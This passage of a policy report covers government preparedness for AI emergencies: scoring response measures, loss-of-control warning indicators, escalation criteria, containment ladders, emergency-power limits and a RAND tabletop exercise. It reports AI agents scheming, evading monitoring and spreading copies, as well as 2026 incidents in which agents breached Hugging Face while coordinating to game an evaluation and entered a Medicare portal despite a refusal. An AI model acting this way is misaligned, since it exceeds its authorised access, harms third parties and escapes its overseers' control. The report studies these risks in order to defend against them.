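- **Side effects (X):** from 1, money and effort only, to 3, harm that lasts for years after the measure ends or falls on people who faced little of the risk.

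Timing affects these ratings because a shutdown may work on the first day but not on the tenth. The rater therefore divides the scenario into moments and finds the earliest one at which the need exists, a well-meaning government would know about it and agree to act, and the action could reach its target. The rater judges effectiveness, necessity and side effects at that moment, assuming that the measures that would normally come before the one being rated are missing and those that follow it are in place. The rater writes down reasons before giving scores.

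A government then chooses a decision rule that fits its goals. Each rule counts the scenarios in which a government capability meets certain conditions:

| Rule | Conditions |
|---|---|
| No-regret | Applicable, E at least 2, X at most 2 |
| Decisive only | E of 3, X at most 2 |
| Do no harm | E at least 2, X of 1 |
| Load-bearing | Necessary, E at least 2 |
| Worst case | Necessary, E at least 2, existential scenario |

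In symbols, the no-regret count for a government capability is

|{s : A = 1 and E ≥ 2 and X ≤ 2}|

where the vertical bars mean "the number of scenarios s for which this is true". The conditions are separate, so high effectiveness cannot make up for severe harm, as it could if raters simply added up points. Deployability plays no part in these five rules. Its use is to show which of the chosen measures a government must prepare in advance and which it could improvise.

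A small invented matrix shows how the counting works. Each cell gives effectiveness, then side effects. "N" marks a necessary measure, and a dash marks one that does not apply. Only the escaped model counts as an existential scenario.

| | Pathogen release | Power-grid attack | Escaped model | Attempted coup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put one agency in charge | 2, 1, N | 2, 1 | 2, 1, N | 2, 1 |
| Cut off data centres | – | 2, 3 | 3, 2, N | 3, 2, N |
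| Restore services from backups | – | 3, 1, N | 1, 1 | – |

Putting one agency in charge passes the no-regret test in all four scenarios. Cutting off data centres passes in two, because during the grid attack it would do severe harm. Restoring services passes only in the grid attack. The full counts are:

| | No-regret | Decisive only | Do no harm | Load-bearing | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
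| Put one agency in charge | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Cut off data centres | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Restore services from backups | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

### What the pilot found

The real matrix is mostly empty. Filling it once would mean rating 1,820 pairings, with up to five judgements for each. Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 of the 65 government capabilities, each at most twice, and the raters were members of their own team. They call their results preliminary and hold the exact ranking "lightly".

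In the pilot, coordination (mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries) ranked highest under almost every rule. The exception was the decisive-only rule, under which cutting off deployed models met the conditions in 32 percent of scenarios, the highest figure for that rule, and mobilising institutions did so in 4 percent. Coordination helps a little in almost every scenario, while containment measures such as cutting off models are rarely needed but can decide the outcome when they are.

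The team suggests that if most rules give nearly the same order, a government could act before it has agreed on its attitude to risk. That is attractive, but some of the agreement comes from how the team wrote the rules. Four of the five accept any measure with an effectiveness of at least 2, so a measure moderately useful everywhere will do well under all four. The one rule with a higher threshold ranked a different measure first. A better test would include more rules that require large effects.

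Loss-of-control scenarios needed up to 12 of the 13 rated measures at once, with no substitute for any of them. If that is right, a ranked list can mislead, because a government that funded only the top six measures might get almost no benefit from them in such a crisis. The expected-value formula can mislead for the same reason, since it normally assumes that early spending achieves the most. The figure of 12 is weak evidence because there were so few raters, but it is a reason to compare whole packages of measures as well as single ones.

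Twelve of the 13 mostly required preparation. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62 percent for loss of control and 57 percent for power concentration, compared with 38 percent for biology and 36 percent for cyber, where existing institutions could do more. Four of the 13, all ways to cut off computing hardware, models, deployed systems or infrastructure, were needed only in existential scenarios. A government that wants to prepare for the very worst cases could start with those four.

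### The probabilities hidden in a scenario list

The method counts every scenario equally to avoid assigning probabilities. Critics can object that this amounts to giving every scenario the same probability, and that nobody has defended that choice.

In the invented matrix, cutting off data centres beats restoring services by two scenarios to one under the decisive-only rule. The order reverses if the grid attack has a 70 percent chance of being the crisis that arrives and each of the others has 10 percent, because restoring services is then decisive with probability 0.7 and cutting off data centres with probability 0.2. It can also reverse without anyone mentioning a probability. If the planners describe three attacks, on power, water and hospitals, instead of one, and the ratings are the same in each, restoring services wins by three scenarios to two.

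Mengesha and colleagues accept that equal weighting is a stance and that the make-up of the library becomes the implicit weighting. They reply that explicit weights would bring back the prediction problem they set out to avoid, and that fixing the axes beforehand at least makes the bias visible to others. Anyone with a forecast they trust can add weights afterwards. In an online discussion of *Model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, a defender of such methods also concedes that the charge of arbitrariness is justified and that planning around wildly unrealistic worst cases would be counterproductive, but points to existing research on choosing scenarios well.

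The reply is fair, but the library is still biased towards disaster because the team kept the most severe scenario for each combination. The team also compared its scenarios with the British government's five possible worlds for 2030. Every scenario could occur in at least two of them, but the set fits the fast-moving "Take-off" world better than "Slow Burn". A planner who expects slow progress therefore has reason to discount some of the results.

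Putting one agency in charge passes the no-regret test in every invented scenario, so it stays at the top under that rule whatever the weights. The order of the other two measures can change with the weights, so a planner should try several sets and report which rankings hold across all of them. The pilot does part of this by repeating the count within each threat class, which amounts to putting all the weight on one kind of threat.

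### Fit, backfire and opportunity cost

Neither the formula nor the matrix accounts for who would do the work. 80,000 Hours estimates that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median, and its scoring system lets personal fit add as many as four points, equivalent to a factor of 100. Its staff want a gap that large before they trust a ranking of problems. A mid-ranked project with an excellent founder can easily be a better choice than the top project with a mediocre one. People in a group should also consider where each of them is strongest relative to the others, and spread out across projects accordingly.

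Institutions differ in a similar way. The experts in the Delphi study said that developers of general-purpose AI and governments, regulators and standards bodies bear most of the responsibility for AI risks. A charity can draft a shutdown procedure for data centres, but only the state can give anyone the legal power to use it.

Some projects could leave the world worse off. Logarithmic scores can't represent that harm because negative numbers have no real logarithm, so a funder has to subtract the expected harm before scoring a project. A project with a 60 percent chance of doing 10 units of good and a 20 percent chance of doing 20 units of harm has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2, less than that of a project that reliably does 3 units of good.

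The matrix rates side effects, but the no-regret rule allows a score of 2, so a measure can pass despite considerable harm to third parties. Under the stricter do-no-harm rule, the invented data-centre shutdown passes in no scenarios instead of two. The ratings also cover only the harm from using a measure, not the danger of a government having the power to use it. Raters assume a well-meaning government, even though concentration of power is one of the four threats. An official planning a coup could exploit the authority to switch off data centres. A proposal for such a power should therefore specify who could stop its misuse, however many scenarios the measure passes in.

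The matrix also has no column for what each measure would cost to build, and it is intended to rank measures by priority, not to divide a budget. If one measure helps in 20 scenarios and costs $100 million, while two others each help in a different 12 and cost $10 million each, the two cheaper measures together cover 24 scenarios for a fifth of the money.

Opportunity cost applies to time as well as money. Multiplier's June 2026 essay *Timelines to what?* considers someone who could either start an entry-level policy job in January 2027 or first spend two years on a master's degree that would make them 40 percent more effective until 2036. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, the two options are equally good, because seven years at normal effectiveness equals five years at 1.4 times that.

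The essay then replaces the single date with rough estimates of when the most important decisions about AI will happen: 15 percent before 2029, 45 percent from 2029 to 2036, and the rest later. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt endorsed these estimates. Counting only decisions up to 2036, the person who starts work immediately scores 0.15 + 0.45 = 0.60. The student misses the decisions before 2029 and scores 1.4 × 0.45 = 0.63, so the degree comes out slightly ahead.

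But early work may count for more, because fewer people are doing it and the companies and politicians who matter are easier to identify. Multiplier supposes that work before 2029 counts three times as much. Starting immediately is then worth 0.90, while the degree is still worth 0.63. The essay says that the factor of three may be completely wrong, because it comes from a 2024 survey that asked a slightly different question. But on these figures, any factor above 1.2 favours starting work immediately, and with a factor of three the degree would have to double the student's yearly effectiveness to break even.

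## Writing a response plan for an AI emergency

A response plan sets out, before an emergency, who will act, on what signal, and with what authority and means. It turns a list of government capabilities into instructions that officials can follow under pressure. Most work on AI response plans concerns loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible.

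*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides the work into detection, verification, response and recovery, much as cybersecurity teams do. Response means containing the AI system and then removing the threat. A government also has to decide who leads and, afterwards, learn from what happened, which makes seven steps. The table applies them to an invented case in which a model has copied its weights (the learned numbers that make it work) onto rented servers.

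| Step | Begins when | Owner | Powers, contacts and means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Monitoring shows an unexplained transfer of weights | Developer's security team | Activity logs; a government number staffed day and night |
| Verify | The developer's call comes in | National AI testing body | Right to inspect logs; outside experts on call |
| Decide who leads | Testers confirm the report, or cannot rule it out within six hours | Head of a named agency, with two deputies | Standing authority to direct other agencies |
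| Contain | The lead agency gives the order | Server companies | Legal power to order a shutdown; tested contacts at each company |
| Remove the threat | Every known copy is offline | Developer and national cyber agency | Right to search servers; means of recognising the model's files |
| Recover | Testers find no copy running | Operators of affected services | Backups; an agreed order for restoring services |
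| Learn | Main services work again | Independent investigators | Access to all records; a deadline for publication |

Without such entries, people would have to negotiate each point while the model was spreading.

### Detecting the signs and checking them

The developer will often be the only one able to see the first sign of trouble. In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) note that detection relies on tests before release and developers' own monitoring, with little checking by outsiders. Models may behave differently when tested, and nobody may be monitoring a modified copy of an openly released model. The RAND team wants governments to consider mandatory incident reporting and to set up protected channels for company employees to raise an alarm.

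They also want a shared definition of loss of control, because it determines when the plan starts. The definition above, from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, covers only very grave events. The definition in a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would include an AI system acting contrary to its instructions or beyond its intended scope, which also happens in minor incidents.

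Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) instead propose three degrees of loss of control in *The Loss of Control Playbook: Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, from the AI testing organisation Apollo Research. They placed 12 scenarios from the literature on scales of severity and persistence, where persistence means how hard the harm is to stop.

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it fairly easily.
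- Bounded loss of control causes great damage. People can still contain it, but with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

Deviation becomes Bounded loss of control at the level of economic damage at which American risk planners treat an event as national. Stix and colleagues worry that without such distinctions people will "cry wolf" over small events and miss the real warnings. A plan for Deviation would need little more than a duty officer and a reporting route. Bounded loss of control would need all seven steps, and no response plan helps once control is lost in the strict sense.

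For the signals themselves, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, adapt a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. They work at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. In their terms, an indicator is a type of behaviour that could signal loss of control, and an indication is documented evidence that it has occurred. They list seven indicators:

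- scheming: pursuing other goals covertly while appearing to be aligned
- manipulation: exploiting vulnerable users or human operators
- deception: systematically creating false beliefs in people
- self-preserving behaviour: avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement
- unauthorised resource acquisition: obtaining access, permissions or human help beyond what the operator allowed
- goal misgeneralisation: competently pursuing an unintended goal that happened to succeed in training
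- model and behaviour drift: gradually losing alignment over repeated deployments

All seven have already appeared in experiments, academic research or products in use, so a single sighting can't be enough to trigger an emergency response. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues therefore grade the evidence for each by how widespread and harmful it is.

| Warning level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators observed anywhere |
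| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in deployed products, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in deployed products with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective, harm at scale |

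A plan needs an action for each level, such as regular briefings at level 2 and a standing crisis team at level 4. Whoever writes it must also decide whether level 4 requires all of its conditions or only one, because otherwise the same evidence could justify very different responses.

Verification is less developed. Gruetzemacher leaves it out of his framework, though he accepts that some incidents could move faster than people can decide. How sure officials need to be depends on what they would do next. Suppose that containment costs C, that an uncontrolled incident would do damage D, and that containment would prevent a share e of that damage. If p is the probability that the alarm is real, containment is worth its cost when

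p > C / (e × D)

In an invented example, an incident would do $2 billion of damage. Isolating one data centre costs $20 million and would prevent half the damage, so it is worthwhile if the alarm has more than a 2 percent chance of being real. Cutting off a regional network costs $600 million and would prevent four-fifths of the damage, so, considered on its own, it is worthwhile only if that chance is above 37.5 percent. A plan should therefore set different standards of proof for different measures, so that officials can isolate the data centre while they are still checking whether they need to do more.

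### When to involve other countries

Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, try to supply one for international action. Their flowchart ends in one of three outcomes: escalate, if countries must coordinate; alert, if they should share information or offer help; and discard, if no international response is necessary. It asks about eight things in order:

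1. Did AI help cause the incident, and how confident are the assessors?
2. Do existing rules exclude it, as some do for military uses?
3. Did AI assist with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did model weights leak, or did the developer lose control?
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones, so that assessors should treat them as a group?
5. What kind of harm has occurred, and is it severe or catastrophic?
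6. Does containing it require other countries?
7. Will permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness elsewhere?

An incident that meets the third criterion goes straight to escalation, even if nobody has yet been harmed. The precedent is the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox. Waiting for proof of harm is especially dangerous with AI, because a developer may see its model help someone with a weapon but be unable to see what that person does next. Gomez and colleagues found that, as of April 2026, most reporting triggers in European and Californian law still depended on confirmed harm.

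They applied the criteria to ten real incidents and classified five as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". The method worked best for distinct, severe events, such as a state-sponsored spying campaign that used Anthropic's Claude. It worked less well for harm that accumulates. At its peak, xAI's Grok was producing about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour, none of which would count as a severe incident alone. Grouping them under the fourth criterion led to escalation, although on the team's numerical scale they scored just below "severe" in several categories of harm and reached it in none. The framework has no rule for combining those scores, so the decision to escalate seems to have depended partly on the assessors' judgement.

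Setting a trigger is even harder for harm that never stops. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07 percent of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A trigger based on the presence of such harm would always be on. Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for abnormal changes instead, as banks do with fraud losses. This would require developers to use the same categories and measure them continuously, whereas they now publish occasional snapshots.

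### Deciding who leads

In American plans for cyber incidents, who leads the response can depend on whether the incident passes a severity threshold. A directive that President Obama issued in 2016 rates severity from level 0 (white) to level 5 (black), and CBS News' *Citing cyber "revolution," Obama issues attack response plan* reports that a high-level federal response begins at level 3 (orange). In a significant incident, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *Cyber Incident Response*, the Justice Department, through the FBI, leads the pursuit of the attackers, while Homeland Security helps the owners of affected systems.

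*Who Is in Charge of Cyber Incidence Response in the Homeland*, an article from the US Army War College, explains that officials have no obligation to form a coordination group when an incident falls short of "significant". Two of the article's three cases affected the whole country but did not meet that threshold, and coordination suffered badly. An AI plan would be safer if any of several agencies could convene such a group early, even for an incident that later proves minor.

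In November 2026, news reports described a US plan for responding to a "black-level" cyberattack, meaning one that poses an imminent threat to critical infrastructure, the stability of the government or people's lives. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *ΗΠΑ* (2026), a Greek summary of *Newsweek*'s story, traces the plan to a draft update of the 2016 National Cyber Incident Response Plan. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the draft in December 2024 and accepted public comments until 14 February 2025. The November reports still describe it as a draft, so the 2016 version appears to remain in force.

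CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* (2025) covers cooperation between federal, state, private and foreign bodies. According to Nextgov's *CISA issues updated draft of national cyber incident response plan* (2024), the plan divides the work into repairing systems, dealing with the attacker, intelligence support and the victim's own response. A runaway AI could easily cause a black-level incident, but the plan's division of work suits such an incident poorly. There may be no human attacker for the FBI to pursue, and the organisation best able to stop the AI may be its developer.

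According to EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring*, the White House is reorganising its cyber teams under two security councils and has given no completion date. Townhall's *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (2026) reports that Sean Cairncross lost his post as National Cyber Director in November and that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, was filling in. Clayton also chairs the administration's Super Intelligence Force. Because he holds three roles, a response plan should name a deputy for each.

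The United States relies on developers' cooperation for early warning. A June 2026 executive order invites them to give the government access to models with advanced cyber abilities for up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out mandatory licensing (National Law Review, *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

Mengesha and colleagues report that Britain's 2026 National Capabilities Assessment covered all 23 of the government's response capabilities and, for the first time, had a "red team" challenge the results. But they find that the country's risk register treats AI as a long-term influence on other risks, not as a possible emergency in itself. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make emergency regulations that last up to 30 days, but these lapse sooner unless Parliament approves them within seven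 days of receiving them. The Act was not written for AI, so officials would have to work out in advance which shutdown orders it could support.

In the European Union, the code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to assess and reduce loss-of-control risk, and the AI Act requires reports of serious incidents. The Act as adopted in 2024 also allows the European Commission, from August 2026, to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model and to fine one that refuses. These powers give the Commission leverage over a company with a product on the European market, but much less over an escaped copy of a model on servers in another country.

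### Containing the system

Gruetzemacher mainly proposes preparing two kinds of containment. The first is for accidental loss of control, which arises from the way systems interact, for instance when many AI agents react to one another faster than people can follow. It uses circuit-breakers, which automatically slow or disconnect the systems and which people can quickly reset. Stock exchanges similarly halt trading when prices fall rapidly, and nuclear reactors shut down when they exceed safety limits. If a circuit-breaker fails, it should leave the systems disconnected.

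In an adversarial loss of control, an AI system deliberately works against human control. The system would adapt to each countermeasure, so Gruetzemacher recommends a ladder of increasingly severe steps, each authorised at a higher level of government than the last. Officials would keep every step in place until they had verified that the threat was gone. He borrows the ladder from nuclear strategy, where it is used to signal resolve, but uses it to keep the response in proportion.

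Both kinds target the data centres, networks, robots, factories and electric power that an AI system needs to run and spread. Gruetzemacher sorts the measures into three classes.

| Class | Against an accident | Against an adversarial system |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no major infrastructure restrictions | Automatic kill switches, isolated test environments, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, defensive AI |
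| 1: substantial restrictions | Emergency shutdown orders, separation of national networks, controls on computing | Network shutdowns, denial of computing, international response |
| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Shutdown of power and production despite catastrophic side effects |

Circuit-breakers are politically easier to adopt than escalation against an adversary because they resemble existing safety devices and could go into service now. Escalation requires national-security authority. Gruetzemacher considers circuit-breakers generally unsuitable for class 2, since a false alarm could itself cause a catastrophe. He makes a possible exception for when officials can no longer give orders, and suggests that infrastructure operators might need instructions to act if they hear nothing. Such instructions will remain controversial because a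 broken telephone line could then trigger a blackout.

The division depends on knowing which kind of incident is under way. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the two kinds overlap and that his framework does not explain how to tell them apart. Some accidents among deeply embedded AI systems would look like a deliberate attack. When officials can't tell which they are facing, it seems sensible to start with fast, reversible measures and to assume the system is adversarial when deciding whether to lift them. If that assumption is wrong, the system stays offline longer than necessary, whereas lifting the measures too early could release a system that has learned from its first attempt.

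Gruetzemacher suggests that officials should move to a higher class of containment when the incident's damage reaches roughly the cost of that containment. If they count only damage already done, they will act too late against an incident that grows. Suppose total damage starts at $1 million and doubles every day, and containment costs $1 billion. Waiting ten days, until damage passes $1 billion, would bring the total cost to about $2 billion, while acting after three days would keep it to about $1.008 billion. The plan should therefore use expected damage, although forecasts early in an incident will be poor.

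Developers and their customers can make containment easier before anything goes wrong. Stix and colleagues recommend limiting where an AI system works, what resources it can reach and what it may do with them. They prefer this to waiting for better tests of dangerous abilities and tendencies, because an organisation can restrict permissions today. They expect commercial and military pressure to favour broader access in more critical settings, so they also want emergency plans that are easy to put into effect.

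The last-resort options are not reassuring. In 2025 Vermeer, a researcher at RAND, examined three ways to stop an AI system that had spread around the world, and Gruetzemacher describes the results. Shutting down the entire internet would be particularly difficult, and the AI would probably keep spreading through a partial shutdown. A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which a nuclear explosion can produce, could disable electronics over a wide area. Gruetzemacher places this option in class 2, where the loss of medical care, food and water would probably affect billions of people.

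The remaining option is to use specialised AI, either to hunt the rogue system or to crowd it out by consuming the same computing resources. Vermeer himself is unsure that the crowding-out programs could compete. A hunting AI would probably need to be about as free of constraints as its target, and could become a second emergency. None of the three options is a reliable substitute for early detection.

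International coordination matters at every class above 0, because copies of an AI system would probably cross borders. Without foreign help, a government could contain only part of the problem unless it violated another country's sovereignty. Contacts such as the American–Chinese channel for AI incidents therefore belong in the plan.

### Removing the threat, recovering and learning

Containment limits what an AI system can do but may leave it intact. If operators restore the networks before looking for hidden copies, they return to the situation they started with. Gruetzemacher therefore puts removal before recovery. After an accident, removal may be as simple as disabling whatever allowed the systems to coordinate, but an adversarial system could leave dormant copies on ordinary devices or deceive the people who inspect it. He suggests restarting computers in a special "safe mode" that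 allows checks before normal operation resumes.

The most certain methods are to keep some restrictions indefinitely or to replace the affected network and computing equipment. Gruetzemacher doubts that any society would choose them unless the damage were close to existential. Somebody will have to decide how much remaining doubt is acceptable while businesses and hospitals press for reconnection. The plan should name that person and keep the decision away from any company that loses money while offline.

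Recovery has to repair the harm from containment as well as the harm from the AI. A digital shutdown lasting days could disrupt supply chains for food and medicines, and a power outage could be deadlier. Reserves and manual alternatives help people through this. Leaders are also more likely to authorise a severe shutdown if they know the country can survive it. Gruetzemacher thinks such preparations might even deter an AI system that was weighing an attempt to seize control. This claim is speculative, because it assumes the system plans ahead and believes the threat of shutdown.

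He would judge recovery by more than speed. A country might restore its services quickly but leave emergency authority with a few people, or lose its ability to change course later.

The final step could be modeled on civil aviation, where international rules require investigations of near misses that aim to prevent recurrence without assigning blame. Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI framework that required reports of near misses.

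### Two cases from 2026

On 11–13 July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them.

The other incident began earlier but took much longer to come to light. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found it during a review that began after the Hugging Face attack, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The Medicare dates below use Australian time and come mainly from government emails and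 messages described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) covers the public announcement.

| Case | Date | Event | Days since it began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | Attack begins | 0 |
| | 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 5 |
| | 20 July | OpenAI identifies its agents as the likely source | 9 |
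| Medicare | 19 June | Agent gains access | 0 |
| | 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| | 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| | 15 September | Agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| | 19 September | Prime minister's office and AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |
| | 24 September | Prime minister announces it | 97 |

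In both cases, OpenAI's monitoring failed to catch and stop the agents at the time. OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face four days after Hugging Face had made it public. In the Medicare case, nobody outside OpenAI raised an alarm, and the incident might have stayed unknown without the later review. OpenAI then took at least 29 more days to tell the Australian government, which Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called "way too long".

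The Australian part of the delay arose because contacts were missing and it was unclear who was responsible. OpenAI wrote to an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later, on a Friday afternoon. Verification began in earnest on Monday. On Tuesday, the agency told Australia's signals intelligence service about half an hour before closing the portal. By Saturday, it had still not involved the AI Safety Institute. The minister's office asked about this that day, and the institute's general manager then contacted the agency. A staffed emergency number and a fixed list of people to call might have saved several days, but a faster response by officials could not have shortened the first 83 days of the delay.

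The agency had grounds to rate the incident "low" in impact by ordinary cybersecurity standards. The agent reached aggregate statistics and some internal files, but OpenAI and the government found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. However, that rating covers damage to the portal and leaves out what the incident revealed about an AI agent that ignored a refusal. Under Gomez and colleagues' criteria, it would probably lead to an alert as a near miss, or to an escalation if assessors decided that the developer had lost control. An AI response plan therefore needs a separate severity rating for the AI's behaviour.

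There was also no agreement on how to make the breach public. Ministerial staff worried that OpenAI might announce it first, and the agency's security chief planned to ask the company to publish nothing unless both sides agreed. Officials may need time to close a weakness before others learn of it. But an open-ended veto would let a government or a company delay embarrassing news, so a fixed deadline for disclosure would be better.

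The Hugging Face incident shows how hard the categories can be to apply. METR's *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the evaluation scored them. The incident resembles an accident because nobody has shown that the agents planned to seize power, but it also resembles adversarial action because they coordinated against a target. The warning levels are hard to apply too, because the behaviour began in an evaluation, which suggests level 1, but harmed a real company, which is part of the description of level 4. Levels based on where the effects occur would handle such cases better.

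Both incidents would count as Deviation in Apollo's terms, and neither required anyone to shut down national infrastructure. They are good evidence about reporting and ownership, but little evidence about whether class 1 or class 2 containment would work. Australia has since set up a taskforce to review its procedures, and the government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. Rehearsals can test some of the steps that these incidents did not involve.

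### Limits on emergency powers

The authority to close data centres or networks can be abused. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that fear of AI could make emergency rule seem normal before any emergency occurs. It points out that many American states wrote their emergency laws for floods, fires and enemy attacks. These laws often cover any "man-made" disaster and allow governors to suspend regulations, restrict movement and take private property. During the COVID-19 pandemic, courts, voters and legislatures limited such powers only after governors had used them. Pennsylvania's voters, for example, capped emergency declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extends them.

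Cato proposes setting the limits beforehand. A governor would need objective, verifiable findings to declare an emergency, perhaps from a technical body independent of the company involved. An internal warning from an AI company would not be enough by itself. The declaration would lapse unless the legislature approved it within a short period, such as 14 days. It would also expire after a fixed term, and each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence. Legislatures would list the powers available for AI incidents and exclude the most sweeping ones.

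Cato answers the objection about speed by noting that a governor could still act in the first hours. Requiring independent findings makes it harder to act that quickly, since the developer may hold nearly all the evidence at first. The Australian agency took five days after OpenAI's email to confirm a fairly simple weakness. A workable compromise would allow a brief, reversible measure based on the developer's evidence and require independent confirmation to extend it.

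Time limits do little to restrain a measure that causes most of its harm on the first day. Fourteen days without power would be a disaster even if the legislature then refused to renew the order. For class 2 measures, the safeguard has to come before the action, for example a rule that two officials from different institutions must both agree. This slows the response and gives either official a veto, which could be fatal in a real emergency. But one person would find it harder to use a false AI alarm to cut off opponents' communications.

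Excluding the seizure of property, as Cato wants, need not prevent containment. A law could let officials order a company to disconnect specified servers without letting them take over the servers or read what is on them. This power would cover most of class 1 and be much less useful to someone planning a coup. State-level limits would still leave a gap, because an escaped model could be running in several states or countries at once. National governments would therefore need equivalent rules for their own powers.

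## Rehearsing the plan

In a tabletop exercise, participants play decision-makers in an invented crisis and discuss what to do. Officials can use one to practise decisions they did not have to make during the 2026 incidents, such as whether to shut down a network.

### Designing an exercise

The organiser first decides the purpose of the exercise, because it determines whom to invite. An exercise that tests an existing plan needs the people named in that plan, and should produce a list of the steps they couldn't carry out. If there is no plan yet, a more varied group is better at finding out what a plan would need.

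RAND's "Day After AGI" series is exploratory in this way. RAND wanted to learn which judgements participants try to make in an AI crisis, which government capabilities they wish they had, and which plans someone should have written beforehand (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2025). Each session lasts two hours and participants need no preparation, so RAND can repeat it with many different groups.

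The scenario should force the decisions the organiser wants to study. RAND sets its crises 12 to 18 months ahead and tells participants to assume technology and politics are otherwise much as they are today. This keeps them from spending the session arguing about forecasts.

The roles in an exercise should have conflicting responsibilities. RAND asks participants to represent the interests of their assigned post without imitating anyone who has held it. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting, while a subject expert briefs the group and answers questions.

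In each turn, participants get new information and must make a decision. In RAND's format, the second turn usually makes the crisis worse. At the end, the facilitator asks participants to judge their choices in hindsight. Some groups also work backwards from the crisis to identify what could have prevented it.

A dedicated notetaker records what participants ask for and what their discussion implies they lack. If a group argues for twenty minutes about which water plants to disconnect, it needs a list of vulnerable plants, even if nobody asks for one. RAND's analysts then compare the notes from several runs and write an after-action report on the gaps.

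RAND describes those gaps as possible investments for "the U.S. government or other actors", since a think tank can't give agencies orders. A government that runs its own exercise can give every fix a named owner and a test. The entries below are invented, though the first resembles what happened in the Medicare case.

| Gap found | Fix | Owner | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's warning sat in a public inbox over a weekend | Emergency number, staffed day and night | Head of the cyber agency's duty desk | Unannounced call at 3 a.m. |
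| Nobody knew who could order a server company to disconnect a customer | Legal order, drafted in advance | Ministry's chief lawyer | Company's lawyers confirm that they would obey it |
| The group assumed that its phones would work | Separate communication network | Head of government communications | One day's work without the normal network |

Without the last column, an owner could close an item by writing a memo. Participants in a tabletop exercise may discover that there is no emergency number, but once one is set up, only a drill shows whether anyone answers it.

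### The Robot Insurgency scenario

RAND ran this scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Participants played the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. The 50 participants were 17 current or former government officials and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The officials' backgrounds included defence, diplomacy, finance, commerce and intelligence, and some had been deputy secretaries. Nine of the 12 people in the third group were junior analysts, while all 11 in the fourth were current or former officials.

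In turn 1, participants learned of a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks were under way in other countries. Nobody knew who was responsible. In turn 2, set a week later, investigators had confirmed that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through digital systems worldwide and were taking over factories, and their motives were unknown.

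The groups' preferred response depended on whom they blamed.

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | Role of China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and pre-empt further moves, for example in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| Rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop the spread | Essential partner |

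Participants saw these responses as incompatible, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help. They also identified some no-regret measures, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, and isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered.

A calculation shows when to begin with such measures. Suppose officials have time for only one course of action, and that a response aimed at the real attacker would prevent all the avoidable damage, one aimed at the wrong attacker would prevent none, and the general measures would prevent 60 percent whoever is responsible. Officials should then act on their main suspicion only if they are more than 60 percent sure of it. If a wrong guess would also do as much harm as a right one prevents, as a mistaken military response might, they need to be more than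 80 percent sure.

Smith and colleagues report that participants gave priority to three things:

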